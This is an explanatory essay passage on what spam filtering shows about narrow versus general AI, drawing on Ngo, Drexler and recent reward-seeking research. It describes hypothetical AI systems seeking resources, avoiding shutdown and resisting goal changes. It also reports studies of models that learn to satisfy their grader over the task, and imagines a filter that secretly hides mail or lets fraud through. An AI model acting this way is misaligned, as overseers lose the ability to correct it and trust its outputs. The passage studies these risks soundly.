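In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that separate services would stay competitive. He argued that many services would need the same abilities, so combining them would be more efficient. A system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person would also save its owner the trouble of retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of general AI that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

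Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system could do them all. He also observed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. Filtering bulk spam seems to be another example.

Drexler revisited his theory after four years, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his theory described AI development well, because companies were adapting general models to focused roles. But he conceded general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

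Spam filtering partly supports both men's views. In 2019 Drexler expected that pressure to save resources would remove abilities unrelated to a system's task. He joked that the parts of a well-optimised AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". RETVec, Gmail's encoder for disguised words, fits this expectation because it is tiny and can do nothing else.

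A spam filter built from a large language model may contain a great deal of information about chemistry and poetry because the model's developers trained it on all kinds of text. A provider may find it cheaper to adapt such a model than to build a specialised one that can interpret invoices, which is the economy of shared abilities that Ngo described. But the adapted model still does one job, and the provider still has to retrain it if spammers find wording that gets past it.

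### Knowledge, reasoning and goals

People use "general" to describe at least three properties of a system: knowing about many subjects, working out answers to unfamiliar cases when it makes a decision, and pursuing goals by choosing actions for their effects. These properties don't have to occur together.

| System | Breadth of knowledge | Reasoning at the time of decision | Pursuit of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
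| Graham's filter | Words in one person's mail | Combines fifteen probabilities | None |
| Chess program | Chess | Searches through possible moves | Winning the current game |
| Language model fine-tuned to give a spam verdict | Very broad | One pass through the network | None intended |
| AI agent that investigates reported fraud | Very broad | Many steps, including searches | Finishing the investigation |

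The chess program searches hard for a way to win but contains no knowledge beyond chess. Drexler uses machine translation as an example of the reverse. Knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives can all improve a translation, but the system's only task is to translate the text it is given. A spam filter's task is even more limited, since its output can be a single number.

Safety researchers worry most about systems that pursue goals, especially goals with no natural end. Gaining resources, avoiding being switched off and resisting changes to the goal would help a system achieve many such goals. Drexler points out that these steps would only waste effort in a task with a limited scope and duration. Fortune's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014) reports that Musk used a spam filter as an example of a program that might improve itself in pursuit of a harmful goal.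 That filter would need to be able to make plans and carry them out in the world, and getting better at reading spam would not give it that ability.

A fine-tuned model might still contain a goal that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. Even a year of correct verdicts would therefore not rule out such a goal.

Recent research has looked at a specific version of this problem called reward-seeking, in which a model learns to think about what its grader will reward instead of just doing the task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. More varied training makes reward-seeking more likely in this toy model, because reasoning about the grader can help with every task while ordinary skills may help with only a few. This result requires that reward-seeking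 has an initial advantage and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, which its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common.

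The experimental evidence is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training did what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on an open model, Olmo 3, and found no such effect. The models and their training differ, so the effect may occur in some models but not others.

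Fine-tuning a model on spam labels trains it for a single task, so the argument from variety gives little reason to expect this training to produce a reward-seeker. The greater risk is that the provider starts with a model that already became one in earlier training. Even then, a model that can only output a verdict has few ways to pursue a goal. It could do some harm by hiding one company's mail or letting certain frauds through, but the provider could check labelled samples for this and go back to an older filter. A language model in this role is general in its knowledge and to some extent in its reasoning, but it is not the kind of general system that worries safety researchers most.

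That could change if providers give the model more power to deal with messages whose text doesn't show whether they are genuine. When a criminal writes from a supplier's real account, even a very knowledgeable model may not be able to detect the fraud from the message alone. It could do better if it could search old correspondence, look up the new bank account and write to the supplier. But it would then be carrying out plans over many steps, with access to private mail, while reading text that a criminal may have written. Hostile messages therefore create a demand for AI that can act, but a company can protect itself more simply by requiring its accountant to phone suppliers before changing their bank details.

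### What made spam an easy case

Spam filtering had five advantages that many other tasks lack.

| Advantage in spam filtering | A task that lacks it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful labels | Detecting deliberate sabotage in code written by AI | There are few confirmed examples |
| Fast feedback | Auditing companies for fraud | A fraud may stay hidden for years |
| Small cost per error | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | One dangerous order could cause an epidemic |
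| An adversary who needs profit | Protecting a power grid from a hostile state | The attacker can spend millions on one success |
| A central operator who sees all mail | Stopping scams in end-to-end encrypted chats | The operator can't read and compare the messages |

Missing a spam message usually does little harm. Scientific American's *Spam*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, notes that losing a legitimate message can do far more. The spam folder reduces that harm, but there is no equivalent for a dangerous DNA order that the supplier has already shipped.

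The need for profit helped filters because it made spammers repeat themselves. So few recipients buy anything that a campaign has to send a huge number of copies, and the provider gets its labels from those copies. By contrast, a government that wants to get into one power station can prepare an attack for months and use it once, which leaves no earlier copies to label.

The kind of generality a system is pushed towards depends on which of the spam filter's advantages it lacks. Without labelled examples, it has to rely on knowledge from elsewhere, which favours a broadly trained model. If the first mistake would do too much harm, it has to handle unfamiliar cases correctly when they arrive, which favours more reasoning at the time of decision. But a company that sells DNA can hold a doubtful order for a day while an expert examines it, so a narrow program and a person may be enough. A program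 that defends a power grid may have only seconds to respond, which gives its owner a stronger reason to let it choose and carry out its own actions.

Even email doesn't always have these advantages. When a criminal writes a fake invoice for one accountant, labels are scarce, feedback comes late and the loss can be large. The provider still sees the message and the criminal still needs to make a profit, but one payment may be enough.
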